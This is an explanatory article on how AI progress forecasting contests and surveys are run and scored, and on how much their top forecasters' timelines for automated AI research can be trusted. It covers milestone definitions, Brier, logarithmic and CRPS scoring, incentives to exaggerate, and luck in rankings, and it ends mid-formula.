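# The track records of AI progress forecasters and how far to trust their timelines

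## What AI progress contests ask and what timeline forecasts claim

An AI progress contest is a tournament, survey or panel that collects predictions about artificial intelligence on questions with checkable answers and scores them later. Organisers have run such contests since about 2021. Typical questions are about the best score any AI model will reach on some test by the end of the year, or the revenue of the largest AI companies. A timeline forecast instead assigns probabilities to the dates at which AI might reach some milestone, often automated AI research, meaning AI doing AI research and development with little or no human contribution. The same people often make both kinds of prediction, so a reader has to decide whether success at contests is a reason to believe a timeline.

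Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has published AI forecasts since 2020, came third among the 421 forecasters covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* In March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that she no longer saw any solid trend showing that automated AI research would not happen soon. By then she had joined METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited her in an essay on automating AI research in *Import AI 455*.

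### A test score and a date

AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, runs a forecasting survey each year. Its survey on 2025 had eleven questions. Five were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models, and the others covered OpenAI's own risk ratings, company revenue and public concern about AI.

One of the benchmarks was FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and runs benchmarks, developed it with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI says OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the problem set. Forecasters predicted the best score at the end of 2025. The top score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% within weeks, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast was 40%, and the actual best score was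 40.7%.

That question had a fixed test, a fixed date and a known referee. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI, whose testing decided the final answer, measured o3 at closer to 18.7%. But that difference is small enough to leave little room for argument about who was roughly right.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI would fully automate coding. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 10% chance that this would happen by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Nobody could grade this forecast after a year. It would look reasonable whether AI automated coding in 2029 or in 2050. The event happens once, so even its arrival would give only one data point about the forecaster.

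Some surveys include both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, strong general forecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 panelists predicted both the value of a METR measurement at the end of that year and the year in which most of the panel would agree that "artificial general intelligence" exists. The institute set a strict standard for the second question, requiring a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

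The experts' median answer was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. These dates assume that the panel will reach agreement before 2100, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting them. The median expert gave agreement by then an 80% chance. For someone who held exactly these views, the overall chance of agreement would reach 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which falls between 2050 and 2065.

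### Probabilities, medians and intervals

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. For a question with a numerical answer, they usually give an interval and a median, which is the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. In January 2026, Cotra forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, what the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be in December of that year. Her median was $110 billion, her 20th percentile was $60 billion and her 80th percentile was $300 billion. This means she saw a 60% chance that revenue would fall between those two percentiles, a range that extends much further above her median than below it.

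A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In the same post, Cotra listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, including organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She gave each a chance of about 80%, so she expected four of the five to come true. If all five had come true, that would not have shown she was badly calibrated, because five events are far too few to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time.

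The same caution applies to intervals. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its members' forecasts. An early combined forecast from 15 members on its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, with half the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The actual result, 40.7%, fell below that range. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees outcomes below the lower quartile one time in four, so this miss alone is weak evidence of poor calibration.

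The 65.7% is an aggregate forecast, which combines many forecasts into one. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Digest calculates its survey's aggregate forecasts by taking each person's median, then the median of those medians.

### Two common yardsticks

Any single benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top, and forecasters increasingly rely on two measures built to last longer.

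METR's time horizon expresses ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR has human experts do the tasks and records how long they take, then runs the model about eight times on each task. It next fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

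P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The horizon is the *t* at which the curve passes 50%. Some contests use an 80% horizon, which is always shorter because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours. The model may finish them in minutes, and it will fail at many tasks that take a person less time.

The measure has become imprecise at the top of its range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but very long tasks remained scarce. Cotra's March post put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that horizons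 were around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's own tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D grows. A model therefore gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and a version of GPT-5 150. ECI values can be converted back into benchmark scores. Cotra estimated in January 2026 that an ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems.

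Neither yardstick measures automated research. Forecasting a milestone from a time horizon requires guessing how long a horizon would be enough, and those guesses can change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

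### What the milestones mean

Most of the milestones in timeline forecasts rest on a thought experiment about how a company's pace of AI progress would change if it removed all its people. Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, also on Planned Obsolescence, names three such milestones. At "adequacy", AI could make some progress alone. At "parity", removing modern AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up.

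Greenblatt forecasts a version of parity. The AI Futures Project uses other milestones, including the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the current wording of the SAR milestone.

| Milestone | What has to be true | In symbols | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, Cotra | Dismissing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25% | A > 0.75B | Planned Obsolescence |
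| Full automation, Greenblatt | Dismissing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5% | A ≈ 0.95B | Redwood Research |
| AI R&D parity | The leading company would do better to dismiss everyone working in AI R&D than to go back to 2020-era AI | A > H | Redwood Research |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | A > H, coding only | AI Futures Project |
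| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | A > H, with the best possible H | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | none | AI Futures Project |

Suppose a company progresses at a pace of 100 with people and AI together, 40 with people alone and 60 with AI alone. It has reached parity but not Cotra's full automation, which would require a pace of 75 with AI alone, and it is even further from Greenblatt's. Cotra places her threshold somewhat beyond parity, but that order is a judgement about how research works and does not follow from the definitions. If scarce computing power held everyone back, so that people alone managed 90 and AI alone 80, the company would meet her threshold without having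 reached parity.

Forecasters can also use the same name for different milestones. In its 2025 model, the AI Futures Project counted a system as TED-AI if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Greenblatt uses the term too, but he thinks this test is a bit weaker than its designers intended, and he also requires the system to beat human experts in every reasonably important field of remote research.

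These definitions are harder to test than benchmark questions, because no company will dismiss its whole research staff to find out whether AI can do the work. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. A ruling on whether AI has reached one of these milestones will therefore usually be somebody's estimate of a counterfactual. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking when its panel will *agree* that the milestone has arrived, but this means forecasting opinion as well as technology.

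### When different dates are compatible

Cotra writes that when timelines are only a few years long, a change of definition can double or triple the median. Greenblatt's forecasts for two similar milestones differed less. In the spring of 2026, he gave a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation by the same date. Surveys show much larger gaps. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. Those two events sound nearly the same, so part of that gap must come from the wording rather than from considered views.

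Two forecast dates conflict only if they are for the same event. In 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and Cotra's for AI research parity was early 2030. One person could hold both views, since coding is only part of research. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, which does conflict with Kokotajlo's because it is two years later. Greenblatt's forecast for parity was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's.

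The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two events can differ from the time they expect between those events. Greenblatt's medians for parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, yet he expected only around 1.75 years between the two if parity came before 2035. These figures are consistent. Suppose progress has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for finishing the first stage is one year from now. There is only a 36% chance that both stages go quickly, so the median for finishing the second is eleven years from now. The medians are ten years apart, even though the second stage will most likely take one year.

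Forecasters also differ in what they assume about governments and companies. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out aggressive attempts to slow AI down. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Someone who expects a pause could accept that forecast and still bet on a later date.

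## How a contest turns answers into a ranking

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. A year later the organisers ruled on the answers, which forecasters call resolution, and published a leaderboard. Several things went slightly wrong with the contest, and most of them could happen to any contest about AI.

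### Who entered and what they submitted

The organisers publicised the survey on Twitter, through AI Digest's mailing list and among people they knew. Some well-known AI researchers, including Cotra and Greenblatt, shared their own forecasts, and some of their followers may have entered as a result.

Epoch AI reports that 73% of the entrants claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Few entrants expected AI to stall, so anyone who came high in this ranking did so against several hundred people who already took fast AI progress seriously.

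Entrants gave a probability for each of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a median for the questions about benchmarks, revenue and public concern, and could add an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Every question was optional, and most people left out the intervals. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems made by METR, 380 people gave a forecast but only 149 gave a valid interval. The revenue question received 317 forecasts and 111 valid intervals.

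For most entrants, then, the organisers had a best guess but no record of how sure the person was. The survey's aggregate forecast is the median of everyone's medians, so a few extreme entries can hardly change it, but it would also be the same whether the entrants were nearly certain or had no idea.

### What counts as an answer

The organisers needed rules for what counts as the best score on a benchmark, because a company might let its model attempt each problem a thousand times, or spend more on computing than a team of experts would cost. Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, copied these rules into markets that matched the survey's questions.

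Manifold's RE-Bench market lists the main conditions. An AI system could use tools and supporting software, but it could not have a systematic unfair advantage over the humans who did the same tasks. Its computing could not cost more than the wages of a person who did the task equally well. If a model had seen the test material in training and scored much higher because of it, the score could be adjusted or thrown out.

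The number of attempts allowed varied by benchmark. On RE-Bench, a system could submit the best of many tries, because the human testers could also see their scores as they worked. Manifold's FrontierMath market allowed only one attempt, on the grounds that mathematicians normally have to commit to one answer. The organisers also allowed only one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, so Binksmith and colleagues did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which they described as the best of five attempts.

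Epoch AI nevertheless lists 71.7% as the score after o3's announcement in its results table. It also found that some entrants had reasoned from the older figure of 55%, probably because the organisers took several weeks to update the survey's reference numbers. Two people who agreed on how fast models were improving could give quite different forecasts if one started from 55% and the other from 71.7%.

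The cost limit was also awkward to apply. The survey gave o3's FrontierMath score as 24%, but the organisers marked it as unconfirmed because they did not know what o3 had cost to run. They called it their best guess, made by estimating the costs of o3 and of human mathematicians and interpolating.

Bettors on Manifold later argued about a 32% score that OpenAI had reported for its o3-mini model. One thought that nobody should rely on companies' reported results, because companies had strong reasons to inflate them, and that a score under special conditions was useless for comparing models. Another replied that extra computing and supporting software were legitimate as long as nobody checked the attempts against the answer key. Their underlying disagreement was about whether the question concerned a model or everything a company could build around it. The dispute did not affect the survey's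 final answer, which came from Epoch AI's own tests.

### Questions that changed after people answered

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, when the survey had been open for less than three weeks. Cotra recalls on Planned Obsolescence that she had entered a week earlier. o3's score on FrontierMath was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who entered before the announcement. Later entrants knew this and generally predicted faster progress.

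AI Futures Project ranks the 138 people who forecast before the o3 announcement separately from the 275 who forecast after it, and also reports a combined ranking of all 413. The separate rankings make comparisons between individuals fairer but do not help with the aggregate forecast. According to Epoch AI, the earlier entrants' median forecast on FrontierMath was around 30 points too low, and the later entrants' was around 10 points too high. The overall median was almost exactly right, partly because of how many people happened to enter before and after the announcement.

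The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with a survey it opened on 20 April 2026, which asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR updated its results to include a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some of the survey's starting figures were out of date when it opened. The survey listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

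The revenue figure was further off. The organisers added OpenAI's August 2024 annualised revenue of $3.6 billion to about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, to get $4.7 billion. Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the survey's number and $19.2 billion from the better one, so the same judgement about growth would have earned different scores.

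Cotra's own entry shows how hard it can be to work out why a forecast missed. She predicted about $17 billion, and at first blamed the miss on misreading the question, which she thought asked for total revenue in 2025 rather than December's revenue multiplied by twelve. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected, in which case the low starting figure contributed to the miss and the misreading made no difference. The question also became less clear during the year, because xAI acquired the social network X and the organisers had to estimate how much of the combined company's revenue came from AI.

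OpenAI caused a different problem in April 2025, when it replaced the framework behind four of the eleven questions. The old framework rated models on cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Two of OpenAI's systems had already reached the levels named in the cybersecurity and autonomy questions, so those resolved as "yes". The new framework had no persuasion category, and the organisers cancelled that question. It still covered biological and chemical risks, but differently. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the CBRN question would also end without an answer, but Epoch AI's final table lists it as "yes".

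Either ruling is defensible. OpenAI was no longer using the scale that the question named, but it did report a "high" rating for something close to the old category. The median entrant had put the chance of "yes" at only 30%, so cancelling the question would have saved most entrants from a bad score.

### Depending on what companies test and publish

The benchmark questions were about the best score that any AI system achieved, but the organisers could use only scores that somebody had measured and published.

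RE-Bench has seven tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. The organisers settled the question using Google's Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which covered only five of the tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them.

Leaving out two tasks matters because some have much more room for improvement than others. The survey's estimates of the highest possible score ranged from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks, with an average of 1.82. That average would be 1.54 without the two highest estimates and 2.03 without the two lowest. A score of 1.13 is more impressive if the tasks with the two highest estimates are the ones left out. An entrant who had forecast the average of all seven tasks could not have known which ones would be dropped.

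For Cybench, the organisers relied on Anthropic's own test, which ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 challenges. It solved 32, or 82%. Counting the missing challenge as a failure would have lowered the score only to 80%. The bigger uncertainty was whether a company would publish such a score at all. Some entrants forecast low because they expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking. A low forecast could therefore reflect doubt about AI's abilities or doubt that a company would publish the result.

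OSWorld, which tests whether AI can use a computer, had a less stable set of tasks. A major update in July 2025 changed most of them, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. The organisers also raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. Suppose one entrant had forecast 65% and another 75%. They would have missed the original score by 1.3 and 8.7 points, so the first entrant would have ranked higher. The revision would have changed those errors to 7.6 and 2.4 points, putting the second entrant ahead.

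### A referee who also forecast

Eli Lifland was in charge of resolving the questions and chose the scoring method, but he also entered forecasts. He explains in AI Futures Project's announcement of the next survey that he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard to address this conflict of interest. A favourable ruling therefore could not bring him public credit.

Anonymity does not remove every conflict. A referee's expectations may still influence how he rules on an unclear case, and some of Lifland's colleagues appeared on the leaderboard by name. The RE-Bench ruling is mild evidence that he did not favour them. Two of those colleagues had predicted faster progress than the official 1.13, and this was their worst question relative to the rest of the field. An organiser who wanted to help them could have argued that stronger models had not been tested.

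The organisers also published their reasons for each ruling, so anyone who suspects a bias can check them. Contests could avoid the conflict by appointing a referee who does not forecast and announcing the scoring formula before entries close.

### Scoring a probability

Once the organisers have ruled on a yes-or-no question, they need a formula that compares each probability with the answer. The most common is the Brier score:

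Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the CBRN question, which resolved as "yes", a forecast of 30% would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and a forecast of 80% would score 0.04. (Some contests add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty pay. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. Their expected score is

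q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term comes from the event's uncertainty, and nothing the forecaster reports can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the report matches the belief. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The distance between *p* and *o* lacks this property, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. They could therefore lower their expected penalty by claiming to be certain when they are not.

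The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better:

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

The two formulas differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Logarithmic score if yes | Logarithmic score if no |
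|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

If the event happens, someone who said 1% does twice as badly as someone who said 30% on the Brier score, and nearly four times as badly on the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no number of good answers can offset. That is harsh, but calling an event impossible is a worse mistake than calling it unlikely. Organisers who use the logarithmic score usually set a minimum probability so that one such answer can't decide the contest.

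### Scoring a number

For numeric questions the usual counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies to a whole probability distribution, which it treats as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts. For every possible value *z*, the distribution implies a probability *F(z)* that the result will be *z* or less. The CRPS takes the Brier score of each of these probabilities and adds them all up:

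CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

*H(z)* is 1 if the actual result was *z* or less, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

On the survey's revenue question, the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A forecaster who was certain of $16 billion would have the same median as one who gave equal chances to $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion.

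For the certain forecaster, the CRPS is just the size of the miss, 14.4. The other forecaster's implied probability is one-third between 8 and 16 and two-thirds between 16 and 32. The calculation has three parts:

(1/3)² × 8 + (2/3)² × 14.4 + (2/3 − 1)² × 1.6 ≈ 7.5

The uncertain forecaster receives about half the penalty because they had allowed for a result near $30 billion. If revenue had been exactly $16 billion, the certain forecaster would have scored a perfect 0 and the uncertain one 2.7.

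A contest can reward this kind of caution only if entrants submit a spread as well as a median. Most entrants in AI Digest's survey gave only a median, so the organisers could not have calculated a meaningful CRPS for them without inventing a spread. With a median alone, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, and the two forecasters above would get the same score.

Scores from different questions are also hard to add together because the units differ. A miss of 14.4 means billions of dollars on one question and percentage points on another. The Social Science Prediction Platform (2025), which collects forecasts of research results, divides each prediction by a standard deviation before it calculates the error, which makes errors on different scales roughly comparable.

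The choice of scale can decide who wins. On the revenue question, forecasts of $16 billion and $45 billion missed by $14.4 billion and $14.6 billion, so a scorer who counts dollars would rank them about level. But the lower forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the higher one by a factor of about 1.5, so comparing ratios would clearly favor the higher one. Ratios seem more natural for something that grows by multiples, but if the scorer chooses the formula after the results are in, it can always look as if it was chosen to favor the winner.

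### Comparing people who answered different questions

Optional questions make simple averages misleading. Suppose a contest has an easy question, on which entrants average a Brier score of 0.05, and a hard one, on which they average 0.50. Ana answers only the easy question and scores 0.06. Ben answers both and scores 0.04 and 0.40. Ana's average is 0.06 and Ben's is 0.22, so Ana seems far better, although Ben beat her on the easy question and did better than average on the hard one.

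The usual solution is to compare each answer's score with the other entrants' scores on the same question. By this measure, Ana was 0.01 worse than the field, while Ben was 0.01 better on one question and 0.10 better on the other. This comparison keeps a proper scoring rule proper, because entrants can't change the scores they are compared with by altering their own forecasts.

A contest also needs a rule for skipped questions. If they count as zero, the contest treats the person as having done exactly as well as the field on them, and someone who answers a single question cannot get a large total. If the organisers average over answered questions only, one lucky answer can produce the best score in the contest. Under either rule, people gain by skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than others. Requiring a minimum number of answers reduces the problem. The Social Science Prediction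 Platform includes people in its ranking by average error only if they have made at least ten numeric forecasts with known results, spread over at least five studies.

AI Digest's leaderboard seems to have used some kind of relative score, though neither Epoch AI's analysis nor AI Futures Project's announcement gives the formula. Epoch AI reports that scores ran from about −6 to 2. On the benchmark questions, it found that entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, while those who expected them later averaged 0.059. Scoring entrants against the field would produce averages this close to zero. It would also explain the long negative tail, because when most people are roughly right, it is easier to do much worse than them than much better.

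### Why competing for first place rewards exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but honest forecasts may not give them the best chance of finishing first.

Suppose 100 people enter a contest with five independent yes-or-no questions, and everyone believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening. If they all report 80%, they tie, and a random draw gives each of them a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 81% on every question, she has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of winning, because she beats everyone if all five events happen. If any event fails to happen, she finishes last, but that is no worse for her than finishing second. Her expected Brier total worsens only from 0.8 to 0.8005.

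The other entrants can follow the same reasoning. One reports 82% to beat her, another reports 90%, and the competition pushes the winning entry towards 100%. Reporting 100% gives an expected total of 1.0, noticeably worse than reporting honestly would, but by then only a perfect run can win.

The effect is stronger when the outcomes are correlated, as they tend to be for questions about AI progress. If the five events always either all happened or all failed to happen, the exaggerating entrant would win 80% of the time.

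Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this incentive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). They found that even under a proper scoring rule, people who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). The organisers hold a lottery for each question, and the winner of each lottery gets one point. With *n* entrants and accuracy scores between 0 and 1, an entrant's chance of winning the point is

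1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. Suppose one entrant gave 80% and another gave 30% to an event that happened. Subtracting their Brier scores from 1 gives accuracy scores of 0.96 and 0.51, so the first has a 72.5% chance of getting the point and the second has a 27.5% chance. A higher expected score now means a higher chance of getting the point, so entrants no longer have a reason to exaggerate.

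A drawback of this method is that the prize depends partly on a random draw. The most accurate forecaster is very likely to win when there are many questions, but with eleven the draw would matter a great deal. The guarantee of honesty also assumes that the events are independent, which is rarely true in an AI contest.

A public leaderboard has some of the same effect as a prize, since people notice only the names at the top. It is hard to tell whether anyone in AI Digest's survey exaggerated their forecasts for this reason. Some entrants predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum for the seven tasks. Epoch AI read their reasons and suspected that they had not considered the maximum, though such high forecasts also look like attempts to stand out.

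### Asking what a panel will say

Many important questions about AI have no public number that could settle them. The Forecasting Research Institute faces this problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it began in June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, whom it chose for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. It chose its experts for their standing in their fields, whereas AI Digest let anyone enter.

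One question from the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes.

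The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although it had not asked how likely each scenario was.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning the election.

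Suppose a panelist believes rapid progress has a 25% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% will choose it even if it does not. Her probability of rapid progress is 25%, but the average share of votes she expects for "rapid" is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, and the single most likely share is 10%. The same beliefs produce all three figures, and she could reasonably submit any of them, depending on how she read the question.

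She should choose which one to submit based on the scoring formula. If the institute penalises the square of the error, her best answer is the average, 30%. If it penalises the size of the error, her best answer is the median, 10%. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design in a reply to Bouchard. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score. Asking what the panel will say gives the institute something it can check and reward. Murphy also pointed out that most LEAP questions have ordinary, easily checked answers.

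This is an advantage, but it makes the question harder to understand and the result harder to interpret. The institute's later question about artificial general intelligence handles the trade-off better. It also relies on the panel's judgement, but forecasters predict the year in which most panelists will agree, so their answers are at least probabilities about a date.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but readers can no longer mistake it for the experts' probability of rapid progress. The correction cannot show how many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of answering the question asked.

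Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. Someone who expected AI to stall completely had to choose it as the best match, and calling so much progress "slow" might lead people to expect more. Murphy replied that others had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. He accepted that the report should make clear that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covers slower outcomes and the rapid one also covers faster outcomes.

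Only an experiment with different wordings could show how much the descriptions influenced the answers. The institute had found a large effect of this kind in a survey it published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this problem was specific to very small probabilities, but said that LEAP would include its own tests of how wording affects the answers.

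## How to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one

Cotra came third of the 413 people in the combined ranking for AI Digest's survey on 2025. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th, and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 16th and 41st. Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI describes as a regular top forecaster, came 14th. All five finished in the top tenth.

Somebody would have come third even if every entrant had picked numbers at random. A high place is evidence of skill only if skilled people finish high more often than others do, and luck can greatly affect the rankings in a contest with eleven questions. Methods from educational testing give a rough estimate of that effect.

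### What the places measured

The leaderboard seems to have compared entrants with each other, so a person could rank high despite some large errors. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question. But the median entrant's revenue forecast was slightly lower than hers, so this miss probably didn't hurt her ranking.

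She also had less information than most of her competitors, because she entered before OpenAI announced o3, while two-thirds of the people in the combined ranking entered afterwards. Among the 138 early entrants, she must have come third or better.

Kokotajlo entered early too. AI Futures Project reports that he came 8th of those 138, while Vollmer came 8th and Larsen 14th of the 275 who forecast later. If scores followed a bell curve, the combined ranking would put Vollmer about 0.7 standard deviations ahead of Kokotajlo. Comparing each of them only with people who had the same information reduces the gap to about 0.3, so more than half of the original gap may have come from when they submitted their forecasts.

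The three colleagues gained most on the field on two questions where the median entrant was wrong in opposite directions. AI improved faster than the median forecast on Cybench, while public concern about AI grew more slowly. Guessing high on everything would have helped them on the first question but hurt them on the second. They did lose ground on other questions by expecting too much, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench.

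If rankings were pure luck, three people chosen beforehand would all finish 41st or better about one time in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence of skill, because the three work together and probably share many assumptions, so a year that suited one of them was likely to suit them all. They are also only part of the staff, because AI Futures Project named only those who had agreed to be named.

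### Eleven questions that count as about three

Several forecasts of AI progress can be closer to one bet than to several, like bets on heavy rain in eleven neighbouring towns. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so people who gave a high forecast for one tended to give high forecasts for others. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, perhaps because they all depend on the same underlying capability. A year of fast progress therefore helps the optimists on several questions at once.

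The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

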